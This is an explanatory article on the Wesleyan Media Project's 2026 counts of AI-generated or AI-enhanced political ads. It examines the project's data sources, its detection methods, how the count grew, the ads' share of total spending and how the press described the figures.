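# The Wesleyan Media Project's counts of AI-generated political ads in the 2026 US midterms

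## What is the Wesleyan Media Project, and what did it set out to count?

The Wesleyan Media Project is a nonpartisan research group at Wesleyan University in Connecticut that tracks political advertising in United States elections. Since 2010 it has given journalists and scholars figures on who advertises, how much they spend and what their ads are about. For the 2026 midterms, it also began to count ads that advertisers had made or altered with AI. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) listed 33 such ads on May 28, with estimated spending of $19.7 million. The list grew to 164 ads and just under $80 million by September 4, and to 220 ads and $137 million by October 11. Greenwood (2026) reported the October totals in a trade publication article, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

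Political scientists Erika Franklin Fowler of Wesleyan, Michael M. Franz of Bowdoin College and Travis N. Ridout of Washington State University direct the project. It continues the work of the Wisconsin Advertising Project, which tracked political ads from 1998 to 2008 and disbanded in 2009. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Project Background* links its founding to *Citizens United v. FEC*, the early 2010 Supreme Court decision that cleared the way for unlimited corporate and union spending in federal campaigns. Interest groups with enough money could already buy detailed data on campaign advertising from commercial firms, and the founders wanted the public to have it too.

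The project launched in late September 2010, weeks before that year's midterms, and had a $100,000 grant from the John S. and James L. Knight Foundation by early November, according to Pesci (2010) in *Knight Foundation Supports The Wesleyan Media Project*. Knight and Wesleyan University also paid for the real-time tracking in 2026. Between those years, the Sunlight Foundation, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, the MacArthur Foundation and the Democracy Fund contributed. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in American politics, supplies information on the outside groups that buy ads. The permanent staff is small, and student research assistants do much of the work of watching ads and recording their content.

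An October 2024 release is fairly typical of the project's work. The Wesleyan Media Project (2024) counted about 71,000 broadcasts of ads for Kamala Harris and 51,000 for Donald Trump over two weeks of the presidential race, with more in Phoenix than in any other market. Taxes came up in 64 percent of the Trump campaign's broadcasts, and health care came up in about a third of the Harris campaign's. The project also sorted ads in House and Senate races by tone. Its work in 2026 was much the same. In June, the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) reported that 55 percent of television ad broadcasts in House and Senate races had mentioned Trump, based on a search of transcripts for his name.

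### Where the data come from

The project gets its raw data from a commercial tracking firm rather than recording television itself. Through 2024 the supplier was Kantar Media/CMAG, which was later renamed Vivvix; the project's 2024 releases credit "Vivvix CMAG." In 2025 the project switched to AdImpact, which lists campaigns, advertising agencies and media buyers among its customers. In AdImpact's announcement of the partnership, Fowler said the reason was the breadth of the firm's data across television, streaming and online platforms.

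AdImpact monitors the national broadcast networks, dozens of national cable networks and more than 1,100 local stations across all 210 US media markets (areas that are each served by one set of local stations). When an unfamiliar ad appears, the system captures it and computes an audio-visual "fingerprint," which it uses to recognize the ad and log the time and place of every repeat. The older firm worked in a similar way, with equipment in each market that detected the breaks between programs and commercials. The project's background page mentions studies that found the older firm's logs highly reliable when checked against the stations' own purchase records, but it cites no such check for AdImpact.

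AdImpact observes when an ad ran and on which station, but not what the advertiser paid. For broadcast television, it works out the price from contracts for political airtime, which stations upload to a public file kept by the regulator, the Federal Communications Commission. According to AdImpact's *Frequently Asked Questions*, software extracts the rates from those contracts, and an algorithm assigns a cost to each broadcast based on the station, date, hour and type of advertiser. AdImpact concedes that handwriting and missing pages cause errors, and that some stations file late or not at all.

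Streaming has no equivalent public file. AdImpact's *Local CTV Ad Trends Report* (2026) describes a panel of 23 million smart TVs whose software identifies what is on the screen. AdImpact uses the ads that appear on those sets to estimate how often each ad ran across all streaming services, then estimates spending from that volume and the going market rates. It therefore has to infer both volume and price for streaming, but only price for broadcast. In the 2022 elections, according to AdImpact's *CTV Integration*, the firm found streaming ads by matching them to ads it had already captured from ordinary television. An ad made only for streaming would have been hard to catch that way, though the firm may have closed the gap since.

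People who work with these dollar figures have long warned readers about their limits. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, used the older firm's data to track state races, and in *State Elections* (2015) it told readers to treat the costs as "a well-informed guess." The Center for Public Integrity (2016) added that the estimates covered airtime but not the cost of making the ads. In 2024, the Wesleyan directors wrote that their television cost estimates were "precisely that: estimates."

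The change of supplier affects comparisons between 2024 and 2026. Ridout, Fowler and Franz (2025), in *Understanding the Message(s)*, left most streaming ads out of their 2024 totals because there was then no comprehensive way to track them. AdImpact's data allowed them to include streaming, which by mid-June 2026 made up 27 percent of the $2.2 billion spent on advertising in races for Congress and governor. Any rise in the totals between the two elections may therefore partly reflect the inclusion of more streaming ads.

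### The units

The word "ad" has two meanings in this field, and the project uses both. The 71,000 "pro-Harris ads" of October 2024 were airings, or individual broadcasts, and a popular ad may have thousands of them. The 220 ads of October 2026 were unique ads, each counted once however often it ran. The two figures therefore can't be compared to judge how rare AI ads were.

Suppose a candidate for governor makes one 30-second ad. Stations broadcast it 1,000 times, and AdImpact estimates that the airtime cost $500,000. The ad adds one to the number of unique ads, 1,000 to the number of airings and $500,000 to estimated spending. If the candidate's opponent then makes an ad that runs ten times at a cost of $2,000, the totals become two unique ads, 1,010 airings and $502,000. Each candidate made half of the unique ads, but the first accounts for more than 99 percent of the spending. AI ads'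 share of unique ads can therefore differ greatly from their share of spending.

Spending also doesn't closely track the number of airings, because airtime varies so much in price. In the two weeks that the October 2024 release covered, 665 presidential ads on the national networks cost an estimated $20.2 million, or about $30,000 each, compared with an average of about $640 in Alpena, Michigan. The price also depends on the buyer. In the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), Ridout explained that Republicans were paying more per ad than Democrats because they relied more on outside groups. Estimated spending is a fair measure of the effort that went into distributing an ad, but it doesn't reliably show how many people saw it.

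The project's totals also leave out production costs. They include only what it cost to run the finished ads, so they don't show any money a campaign saves by generating a scene on a computer instead of hiring a crew and actors.

An election cycle is the two years of campaigning that end with a federal election. For the 2026 midterms, the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) counted from January 1, 2025, so its general spending totals include the 2025 governors' races in New Jersey and Virginia. AdImpact projected $11.6 billion in total political ad spending for the cycle, which would make it the most expensive on record. The AI counts are cumulative over the same period. The October count of 220 ads includes those already listed in September, so adding the three counts together would count some ads more than once.

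Connected TV, or CTV, is the industry's term for the streaming category. The project's definition covers ads that reach a television through a plugged-in device such as an Apple TV or a PlayStation, a streaming set-top box, or a smart TV app such as Hulu or YouTube. In the project's spending tables, "digital" is a separate category for ads on Meta's platforms, Google, Snapchat and X. The AI counts cover broadcast television, CTV and digital venues.

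### What counts as an AI ad

The May 28 release introduced the AI tracking as "a new line of analysis." Coders, the trained people who watch ads and record their features by fixed rules, can answer most of the project's usual questions from the ad itself, such as whether it attacks an opponent, mentions taxes, or has a male or female narrator. The AI tracking was a different kind of task because a finished ad may not show how its images were made.

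The Wesleyan Media Project counts ads "generated or enhanced through the use of AI tools." It sets no minimum amount of AI, so the count includes both ads made entirely by software and conventional ads with a single AI-made image. Each ad must have evidence of AI use. The project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) lists the acceptable kinds: an AI disclaimer (a notice in the ad that AI helped make it), a report by the news media or AdImpact, or a flag from the project's own coders that its team then confirmed.

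The broad definition also affects the spending totals. If the $500,000 ad in the example above contained a single AI-made picture, shown for two seconds, all $500,000 would count toward the total. October's $137 million is therefore what advertisers spent to run ads with some known AI content, not what they spent on AI. Headlines about millions spent "on AI-generated ads" can lead readers to think that software produced every one of those ads in full.

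The project's list of AI ads includes deepfakes, which are video or audio that shows a person doing or saying something they did not do or say. Franz gave the example of an ad in the race for governor of Maine that showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. An ad with an AI-generated backdrop behind a candidate's real speech would also qualify, if the project knew about it. An ad's inclusion on the list does not mean the project found that it deceived anyone.

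Greenwood notes that political professionals also use AI to draft scripts and produce voiceovers. A synthetic voice easily fits the project's wording, but the project's descriptions of its method do not make clear whether an ad counts if a chatbot drafted the script and an actor read it aloud. The question would seldom arise in practice, because coders could not hear whether a chatbot had drafted the script.

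The project also defines the range of elections loosely. Its main spending totals cover races for the House, the Senate and governor. Its AI list covers "political ads," and neither the May nor the September release limits the list to those races. The September version also included issue ads, which promote a cause instead of a candidate. Dividing the AI figure by one of the spending totals to get AI's share of campaign advertising would therefore compare two sets of ads that may not match.

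## How did the project find AI ads and put a dollar figure on them?

The project listed an ad if it carried an AI disclaimer, if the news media or AdImpact reported that it used AI, or if a coder suspected AI use and the suspicion was confirmed. It then added AdImpact's estimate of the ad's airtime cost to the total.

### AI disclaimers

A disclaimer is the strongest evidence because it comes from the sponsor, who is in a position to know what tools went into the ad. Coders only have to find and read the notice, not judge whether an image looks artificial.

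Many AI ads carry no label disclosing the use of AI, and no federal law requires one. By June 2026, more than 30 states had passed some kind of law on AI-generated media in political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The most common kind requires a label on deepfakes, so an ad with an AI-generated street scene behind the candidate may need no label even in a state with such a law.

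Many of the state laws also apply only near an election, typically in the last 60 to 120 days, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Even with a 120-day limit, a deepfake of a candidate in the November election could run without a label in June. California requires political committees to use the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." That wording covers more than deepfakes, so a search for disclaimers probably finds more of them in California than in most states. In late September, Goldin (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that state laws had not stopped advertisers from running AI ads without disclosure.

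Coders can also overlook a disclosure that is there. In April, the Bangor Daily News (2026) covered a Republican deepfake ad about Graham Platner, a Democrat running for the Senate in Maine. The ad had a disclosure in the lower right corner. Ron Schmidt, a political scientist at the University of Southern Maine, recalled that it called the scene a "dramatic reenactment or whatever." If a disclosure said only "dramatic reenactment," someone searching for the term "AI" would miss the ad.

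Online ads are harder to search. Researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) looked for AI in political ads on Meta and Google during the 2024 elections. CSMaP's *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections* describes how they scrolled through the companies' public ad libraries, looking for a small gray line that read "digitally created." They tried exporting the ads to search them by keyword, but the exported data left out the AI labels. The Wesleyan project did not explain in its May or September release how it searched digital ads for disclaimers, so it's hard to know whether it had the same problem.

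The project's figures give a rough idea of how much it relied on evidence other than disclaimers. In May, 48 percent of the 33 listed ads had a disclaimer, so the project must have identified the other 17 or so another way. By September, 69 percent of the 164 listed ads, or about 113, had no disclaimer.

### News reports and AdImpact

Reporters find ads that have no label, and they sometimes uncover uses of AI that a viewer would have little reason to suspect. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes an ad by Jasmine Crockett, a Texas Democrat who ran for the Senate, that used AI to make the crowd look bigger. Reporters can also learn about AI use from the sponsors. The NRSC, the campaign arm of the Senate Republicans, disclosed in a press release that it had used AI to generate part of a digital ad about Janet Mills, the governor of Maine.

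News coverage also identifies ads that use AI only in their audio. WBUR (2026), a Boston public radio station, reported on a radio ad by Brian Shortsleeve, a Republican running for governor of Massachusetts, that used an AI imitation of Governor Maura Healey's voice to list complaints about her record. A coder looking for artificial images would have missed it. But radio isn't among the media listed in the project's AI releases, so the count may not have covered the ad anyway.

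Relying on news reports can skew a list of AI ads because reporters choose what to write about. They are more likely to cover a deepfake in a close Senate race than an AI-generated sunset in a state legislator's ad. In June, the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) described AI as appearing almost exclusively in attack ads. That may be true, but attack ads are also the most likely to draw complaints and press coverage, so a list based on news reports will tend to include a larger share of them than a random sample of AI ads would.

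AdImpact captures far more ads than any newsroom could review, so its reports could fill some of the gaps. But the project hasn't explained how the firm decides that an ad contains AI. AdImpact's audio-visual fingerprint of each ad identifies repeat airings, but it wouldn't show how the pictures were made. The firm might use software, employees who watch the ads, or the same disclaimers and news stories that the project already follows. If it relies mostly on those disclaimers and stories, its reports would add few ads that the project didn't already have.

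### The project's own coders

The project employs many student research assistants, with two coding supervisors, to record the content of television and digital ads. These coders can catch AI ads that have no disclaimer and that no reporter has covered. For some questions the project can search transcripts instead, as it did to count ads that mentioned Trump. But transcripts don't show AI-generated pictures, so a person has to watch the ad to find them.

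The Texas Tribune (2026) examined an ad that showed Wesley Hunt, a Texas Republican, in a polling place. It pointed to clues of AI use that an attentive viewer can spot, such as blurred signs in the background, a US flag with an odd fold, slightly unnatural movements and an overly polished look. Most of these are flaws in the software's output. As video generators improve, coders will probably see fewer of these flaws and find a smaller share of the AI ads in the same amount of viewing time.

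Coders are better at spotting AI when the scene itself is implausible. Most Americans know what Barack Obama looks like and could guess that he didn't take part in a Republican's campaign ad. There is no such clue with an AI-generated nurse in a hospital corridor, because she could be any nurse.

When a coder suspects that an ad uses AI, the project's team must confirm it before the ad goes on the list. The project hasn't described how the team does this. The team might use a technical check. For example, PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization, reported on an image that Texas Governor Greg Abbott posted of what looked like a female version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate. A check with Google's Gemini model showed that Google's own AI tools had generated or edited most or all of the image. Such a result is persuasive, but this check only helps with images from Google's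 tools. The team could also ask the sponsor, or have several people watch the ad and compare their judgments. Some of these methods are much more reliable than others, so "confirmed" could mean anything from near certainty to an educated guess.

### What changed between May and September

The project described its method in an "About the Data" section at the end of each release. The table below combines those notes with the description of the search near the top.

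| | May 28 | September 4 |
|---|---|---|
| AI disclaimer in the ad | Accepted as evidence | Accepted as evidence |
| Report by news media or AdImpact | Accepted as evidence | Accepted as evidence |
| Suspicion by a coder | The team investigates, but coding "has just started" and is behind | Accepted as evidence once the team confirms it |
| What the project watches for | Deepfakes | Deepfakes and other AI visuals |
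| Source of costs | AdImpact's methodology | AdImpact's estimated spending for each listed ad |

In May, the Wesleyan Media Project cautioned that its coders had not caught up with ads that ran through May 24, so most of the 33 ads on its first list probably came from disclaimers, news reports and AdImpact. By September, the coders had had three more months to catch up, and the project listed their confirmed suspicions as a separate kind of evidence. The project had "kept a close watch for deepfakes" in May, but by September it was looking for "AI visuals in ads in addition to deepfakes," which would include an artificial crowd or landscape.

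Some of the rise from 33 ads to 164 may therefore come from better searching. For instance, coders working through a backlog could have found an ad that ran in March and added it to the September total. The project did not report with the September count how many ads each route supplied or when each ad first ran, which would show how much better searching contributed to the rise.

The wider monitoring may also have changed the mix of ads on the list. State labeling laws mainly target deepfakes, and an AI-generated landscape often needs no label. Adding more ads with such landscapes would lower the share of ads with a disclaimer, even if advertisers labeled deepfakes as often as before.

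In both notes, the project said its goal was to assess "known prevalence over time." "Known" means that the count covers AI use that someone disclosed or noticed, so it can rise because advertisers use more AI or because people get better at noticing it.

### Two ads from Maine

Franz cited the ad with Obama and the pile of cash, from the Maine governor's race, as an obvious deepfake that the project caught. The project hasn't said how it found the ad, but any of several methods could have worked.

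A coder who saw the ad would have good reason to doubt that the scene was real footage, and could then look for an on-screen disclosure. Governor Mills had signed a law in March that will require political ads to disclose deepfakes, but Franz didn't mention whether this ad had a disclosure. If it didn't, the project could search for news stories, which are likely when an ad in a statewide race puts a former president in an invented scene. If the search found none, the team could still confirm the coder's suspicion itself.

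The next step is to find the ad in AdImpact's data and add its estimated spending to the total.

Suppose another candidate in the same race makes an ad about the price of lobster. A staff member gets the script from a chatbot and a picture of a harbor from an image generator. The picture appears for three seconds, and the rest of the ad is ordinary footage of the candidate talking. Running the ad costs $400,000.

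The picture makes this an AI ad under the project's definition. But the ad isn't a deepfake, so the Maine law doesn't apply, and the campaign doesn't add a disclaimer. No reporter writes about it. AdImpact logs every airing but doesn't find out how the harbor image was made, and a coder who watches the ad doesn't notice that the image is AI-generated. The ad never gets onto the list, so the project's total is $400,000 too low.

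If a campaign aide tells a reporter about the harbor picture and the reporter publishes it, the project can add the ad and the full $400,000, even though the ad itself hasn't changed. The Obama ad would probably have made the list even if nobody had talked about it, because viewers could see that the scene was invented.

### What the dollar figure measures

The dollar figure is the sum of AdImpact's spending estimates for the listed ads, regardless of how much of each ad came from AI. The Axios article that mentioned Crockett's crowd also described an entirely AI-generated ad by Burt Jones, a Republican candidate for governor of Georgia, that showed his opponent shoveling money into a furnace. If both ads were on the list and had cost the same to run, they would add the same amount to the total.

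The figure may not include all the airtime bought for the listed ads. The project's general spending tables cover local cable, radio and satellite as well as broadcast television, CTV and digital ads. For the AI count, the project named only "broadcast television, CTV and digital venues." It may have used "broadcast" loosely to include cable. If it didn't, the total leaves out any money spent running AI ads on cable.

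The project's dollar figure excludes production costs, where AI most directly affects a campaign's budget. The Bangor Daily News reported that campaigns were using more AI to save time and money.

The counts also exclude unpaid material. Abbott's image of Talarico was a post on X. Crockett posted an AI video on social media that showed her, Trump and others as babies. Bobby Charles, a Republican candidate for governor of Maine, had an AI-generated online game in which players watched him throw axes at a tree. None of these would count unless somebody paid to run them as ads, although a popular post can reach more people than a television ad in a small market.

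The same clip can also spread through both paid ads and free sharing. Citizens for Sanity, a Republican political action committee, paid six figures for an ad campaign with a deepfake of Talarico singing in a dress, according to the Washington Examiner. That spending belongs in a total for AI ads, but if people then shared the clip for free, the extra viewers would not add to the total.

The figure also doesn't show whether viewers believed an ad or voted differently because of it, since AdImpact estimates what the advertiser paid for airtime. In late October, Dale Leal wrote in El País that the electoral and social impact was yet to be seen (*Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, 2026).

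### How the press described it

The $137 million is the cost of airtime for 220 ads by many different sponsors, who might have bought much of the same airtime for conventional ads. The press often made it sound like spending on AI itself. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), published in Fortune, called AI in political ads "a nine-figure budget line", though no campaign has a budget line like that. Further down, the article more accurately referred to videos "made at least partly with AI" and noted that the AI might be a candidate's likeness or just a substitute for stock footage of a handshake.

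In a photo caption in the same article, Fortune described candidates such as Ken Paxton, the Republican running for Senate in Texas, as "pouring cash" into AI-generated ads, but the project's data suggest otherwise. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026), a page that collects its releases, Paxton spent almost nothing on ads between September 8 and 27, apart from about $800,000 that he coordinated with the Republican Party. Outside groups accounted for 82.5 percent of ad spending in the race over that period. Fortune also described a Paxton ad in which an AI-generated Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon, and linked to it on X. If Paxton's campaign posted the ad only there, the ad added nothing to the $137 million.

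The least accurate version appeared in the summary of a Futurism article, *Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop* (Wilkins, 2026), which claimed that nearly a quarter of all spending on midterm ads had gone to AI-generated ones. If $137 million were a quarter of the spending, the total would be about $550 million. But the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026) put the cycle's total at more than $7 billion by late October. The Senate races in Ohio and Texas alone took almost $400 million in four weeks. The $137 million and $7 billion figures may not cover exactly the same ads or dates, but the known AI share was closer to 2 percent.

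*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) uses a better verb for a later figure, since "promoting" at least suggests that the money went to getting the ads in front of people. But "AI-generated" still leaves out ads that AI only enhanced. The same shorthand appears in the headline of an essay by the project's directors, *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026), though an editor may have written that headline.

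### How an ad could get onto the list by mistake

The project has repeatedly warned that it misses AI ads. It has said much less about false positives, or ads on the list that don't contain any AI, though each route could produce some.

The risk is probably greatest with ads that people judge by eye. Strange lighting and stiff movement can also come from ordinary visual effects, heavy video compression or bad acting. A policy specialist told NPR that lawmakers should treat deceptive content the same whether it comes from AI, Photoshop or an actor (Jackson, 2026). That may be sensible for a law about deception, but the project has to distinguish AI from the other methods. An ad with a lookalike actor playing Obama could be just as misleading as the Maine ad, but it wouldn't belong on the list. Photoshop now includes AI tools, so two edited photographs can look almost identical when only one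 meets the project's definition.

Detection software can't fully settle such cases. Capital News Service's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026) cited a study by Gökberk Erol and colleagues in which AI detectors had moderate to high success rates but produced false positives. Matthew Wright, who leads a deepfake detection project at the Rochester Institute of Technology, called the best commercial tools "so-so."

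News reports can be wrong for the same reasons, since reporters use similar tools and look for similar signs. Some politicians also dismiss real footage as AI-generated to avoid embarrassment, a tactic known as the "liar's dividend." If a news story repeated such a claim without checking it, a genuine clip in an attack ad could be mistaken for evidence of AI.

Disclaimers are less likely to mislead, but they can still be wrong. A cautious lawyer might add one to an ad that had only conventional editing, since an unnecessary disclaimer causes less trouble than a missing one. The project would have little reason to question the disclaimer.

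The project counts the full cost of each ad's airtime, so even a few errors could matter. The 164 ads in September had an average estimated cost of almost $490,000. If ten of them were listed by mistake and each cost the average amount, the correct figures would be 154 ads and about $75 million. The project calls its totals minimums, which is right as long as the AI ads it missed cost more than the ads it listed by mistake. This seems likely, because an ad like the one with the harbor could easily escape notice, but neither amount is known.

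Outsiders can't check the count because the project doesn't appear to have published its list of AI ads, its coding rules or any error rates. The May and September releases include none of these. As of late November, the latest releases on its elections page were about Senate spending and the issues in the ads. The project sometimes posts data, so it may still release the list.

Measuring the error rate would take extra work. The project could have two coders watch the same ads separately and report how often they agreed about AI, but both could be fooled by the same lookalike. A better test would mix AI ads with conventional ones whose makers had explained how they produced them, and count how many of each the coders got wrong. Publishing its list of AI ads would be easier. Sponsors could then object if one of their conventional ads was on it, and journalists could look up how much of the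 $137 million came from ads like Burt Jones's and how much from ads with a single artificial picture.

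## How did the count grow between May and November 2026?

The number of ads on the Wesleyan Media Project's list and the estimated spending on them both grew about sevenfold between May and October. The table shows the three counts, followed by averages and gains calculated from them.

| | May 28 | September 4 | October 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique ads | 33 | 164 | 220 |
| Estimated spending | $19.7 million | just under $80 million | just over $137 million |
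| Average spending per ad | $0.60 million | $0.49 million | $0.62 million |
| Days since the previous count | | 99 | 37 |
| Ads added | | 131 | 56 |
| Spending added | | about $60 million | about $57 million |

May 28 and September 4 are publication dates, but October 11 is the last day of data in a release published on October 15. The May release also used spending data that ended four days before publication. If the September release did the same, its count ran through August 31, and the last interval was 41 days instead of 37.

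Either way, the list grew at a similar pace before and after September, by about 1.3 ads a day over the summer and 1.4 or 1.5 a day afterward. Daily spending increased much more, from about $0.6 million to about $1.5 million.

According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), 20 of the 33 ads on the first list had premiered since the start of April. The other 13 premiered over the previous 15 months, fewer than one a month. The September release has no matching figure for the 131 ads added over the summer, some of which may have premiered before May.

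Salon reprinted the essay by Ridout and Franz on October 6, with "almost 170" ads and $80 million in the headline. These are almost certainly the September figures, rounded, rather than a fourth count. If they were current on October 6, the project would have had to add about 50 ads and $57 million in the next five days.

### What the added spending includes

If all of the last $57 million went to the 56 new ads, they cost about $1 million each, twice the September average. They may have cost much less, because ads already on the list could keep running and adding to the total.

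Suppose the September list includes an ad that has cost $300,000 so far. Its sponsor keeps it on the air for another month, and by October 11 AdImpact's estimate has reached $800,000. The project's spending total goes up by $500,000, but the number of ads stays the same. Suppose also that in late September a coder finds another ad, which ran only in July and cost $400,000. That adds one ad and $400,000 to the October count, though the sponsor spent all the money before September.

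The $57 million therefore combines later spending on the 164 older ads with the full cost of the 56 new ones, whenever they ran. If every older ad had stopped running by September 4, the new ads would have averaged $1 million each. If the new ads instead matched September's average of $0.49 million, they would account for about $27 million and the older ads for the other $30 million.

Some of the older ads had surely stopped airing. The May release covered a period of primaries and runoffs in Georgia, Kentucky, Alabama and Texas, and an ad attacking a primary opponent has little use once the nomination is settled. Other ads could have run from summer until the election. AdImpact logs airings by date, so the project could divide the $57 million between old and new ads, but it hasn't published that breakdown.

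The same problem affects the first interval, though probably less, because the May list had only 33 ads whose later airings could add to the total. If the whole $60 million had gone to the 131 new ads, they would have averaged $0.46 million each.

This also makes the average spending per ad hard to interpret. An ad that started the day before a count has cost very little, while one that has run for three months may have cost millions. The average can fall when many new ads are added and then rise as those ads stay on the air, so the dip in September doesn't mean that sponsors were losing interest in AI ads.

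### AI ads as a share of all ad spending

Campaigns buy more advertising of every kind as an election approaches, so the growth in AI ads is more informative when compared with total ad spending. However, it is hard to find totals that cover the same races and media.

In late May, the $19.7 million spent on AI ads was about 1 percent of the just under $2 billion spent on House, Senate and governor's races. That total included local cable, radio and satellite, which the AI count may leave out. Those and a few smaller categories made up roughly a sixth of the total in mid-June, based on the Wesleyan Media Project's breakdown. Without them, the AI share in May would have been about 1.2 percent.

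AdImpact's totals are much larger because they cover more than those three kinds of races. Barrett Media (2026), a trade site for broadcasters, reported that AdImpact had recorded $3.24 billion in political advertising by April 30. That was over $1 billion more than the project's total nearly four weeks later. Spending on AI ads was about 0.6 percent of AdImpact's total.

The closest total to compare with the September count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living*, which put spending on the same three kinds of races at just under $3 billion through August 9. Dividing the AI figure by that total gives 2.7 percent, which is too high because the AI count includes almost four more weeks of ads. The total had grown by about $13 million a day since late May. At that rate, it would have reached roughly $3.3 billion by September 4, for an AI share of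 about 2.4 percent. The real share was probably a little lower, since campaigns tend to spend faster as the election gets closer. The share is again smaller when measured against all political advertising. AI ads were about 1.3 percent of the August total in The Desk's *Political ad spending reaches $6.1 billion as 2026 midterm cycle accelerates* (2026).

The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) gives the October total as $7 billion. This figure probably covers the same three kinds of races as the project's earlier totals, because a total for all political advertising would have passed $7 billion well before the project announced it on October 29. The broader total had already reached $6.1 billion in August, and Senate races alone added nearly $1 billion between September 8 and October 11.

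That total also ends about two weeks later than the AI count. Between October 12 and 25, the Senate races in Ohio, Texas, Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas accounted for about $405 million. Subtracting only that amount leaves around $6.6 billion, which puts the AI share on October 11 at about 2.1 percent. Subtracting House, governor's and other Senate races from the same two weeks would raise the share slightly.

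| AI count | House, Senate and governor's races | All political advertising |
|---|---|---|
| May | about 1.0% | about 0.6% |
| September | about 2.4% or slightly less | about 1.3% |
| October | about 2.1% or slightly more | no matching total |

The shares in the middle column are rough, because the AI list isn't limited to those races and the September and October estimates depend on the adjustments above. Still, the share appears to have doubled between May and September and then stayed about the same.

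The AI share would be very different with another total. *The 2026 Political Ad Tally So Far* (Greenwood, 2026) reported an AdImpact tally of $3.8 billion on October 14, which would put the share at 3.6 percent. But that tally can't have covered the same spending as AdImpact's much larger totals from earlier in the year. It is close to the $3.73 billion that Republicans and Democrats had together spent on television, according to MediaPost's *Political TV Ad Spend Up 30% Through Mid-October* (2026), so it may have had a similarly limited scope. The AI count includes streaming and digital ads, so dividing it by a television-only total would make AI ads look more common than they were.

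### More AI ads, more airtime or better detection?

The list and its dollar total could have grown because advertisers made more AI ads, because they bought more airtime for existing ones, or because the project got better at finding them. All three probably contributed, but their relative importance seems to have changed over the year.

Growth in advertising overall could account for all of the added spending on AI ads after September. By the estimates above, total spending on House, Senate and governor's races nearly doubled between early September and October 11, while spending on AI ads rose by about 70 percent. If AI ads had kept their September share of the total, spending on them would have risen by at least $57 million.

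The Wesleyan Media Project counted about 218,000 broadcast airings for the two parties in Senate races between September 14 and 27, and 268,000 in the following two weeks, an increase of 23 percent. Spending in those races was about $463 million between September 28 and October 11, compared with about $210 million for all House, Senate and governor's races together in two weeks of May.

Airtime explains much less of the summer's growth. Total spending rose by about two-thirds between late May and early September, while spending on AI ads quadrupled. If spending on AI ads had grown only as fast as the total, it would have reached about $33 million by September. The other $47 million or so must have come from wider use of AI, better detection, or both.

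Better detection probably raised the summer count noticeably as the coders caught up, but the releases don't show by how much. If 30 of the 131 ads added by September had first run before the May count, for example, the project would have found about one new ad a day over the summer, not 1.3. The increase to about 1.5 a day in the fall would then look more like real growth. But if the coders were still adding older ads they had missed in September, some of that increase would also be due to late discoveries.

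The best evidence of wider use in the project's own data is that 20 of the first 33 ads premiered in April or May. Ridout called it "a rapid increase in the use of AI ads." Discovering an ad late doesn't change its premiere date. But the spring was also primary season, when campaigns released many new ads, with or without AI. The project didn't report how many ads premiered in total, so its data don't show whether AI ads made up a growing share of new ads. News outlets may also have covered AI ads more that spring than in 2025, which would have made the project more likely to hear about the recent ones.

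A survey by the American Association of Political Consultants provides some evidence from outside the project that political professionals were using AI more. Greenwood described the survey in reporting the October count: 83 percent used AI tools for work at least weekly, up from 59 percent a year earlier. The survey doesn't depend on anyone spotting AI in a finished ad, but it covers all kinds of work. A consultant who uses a chatbot to write fundraising emails may never put an AI-generated image on television.

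Advertisers very likely made more AI ads during 2026, since the list kept growing through the fall and consultants reported using the tools more. The project's figures don't show how many more. They also don't clearly show that AI ads took a larger share of campaign spending after September, even though the total rose by $57 million in less than six weeks.

### The $187 million figure

On November 12, after the election, Deck reported a higher figure in a short item for Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about journalism. Deck wrote that campaigns had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, and credited Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, the journalism nonprofit that owns PolitiFact.

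Nieman Lab doesn't identify who produced the figure, the last day it covered or how many ads it included, and the item's link to the original article is broken. The project's page of 2026 releases had no post-election AI count as of November 24, so it doesn't provide those details either.

The $187 million figure could plausibly be an update from the Wesleyan project. It is $50 million higher than the October total. Spread over the 23 days from October 11 to the election, that is about $2.2 million a day, up from about $1.5 million between the previous two counts, which is believable for the last weeks of a campaign. Deck also wrote that the spending was more than 3,000 times higher than in the 2024 cycle. That fits the project's 2024 figure of under $50,000, since $187 million is at least 3,740 times as much.

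According to the Nieman Lab item, 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, which doesn't fit so well with the project's October count. In that count, Republican advertisers accounted for 81 percent of the ads, or about 178 of the 220. To reach 90 percent by Election Day, the project would have had to add about 200 more ads, all of them Republican, almost doubling the list in just over three weeks.

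The 90 percent may be a share of spending. Rogelberg reported that Republican campaigns and political action committees accounted for 88 percent of the spending on AI ads in October, so a rise to 90 percent would not be surprising. Or the figure may come from a different count, since AdImpact and CNET also tallied AI ads. Until the source is clear, it would be risky to treat $187 million as the fourth point in the project's series or to use it to calculate how fast AI ad spending grew in the final weeks.

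If the figure is right and covers the whole cycle, it is only about 1.6 percent of the $11.6 billion AdImpact projected for all political advertising, as reported in TV Tech's *Study*.

### The comparison with 2024

The project identified less than $50,000 in spending on AI ads in the 2024 cycle. Ridout described the change to Fortune as a rise from "about zero." Based on the October count, spending was at least 2,700 times higher in 2026.

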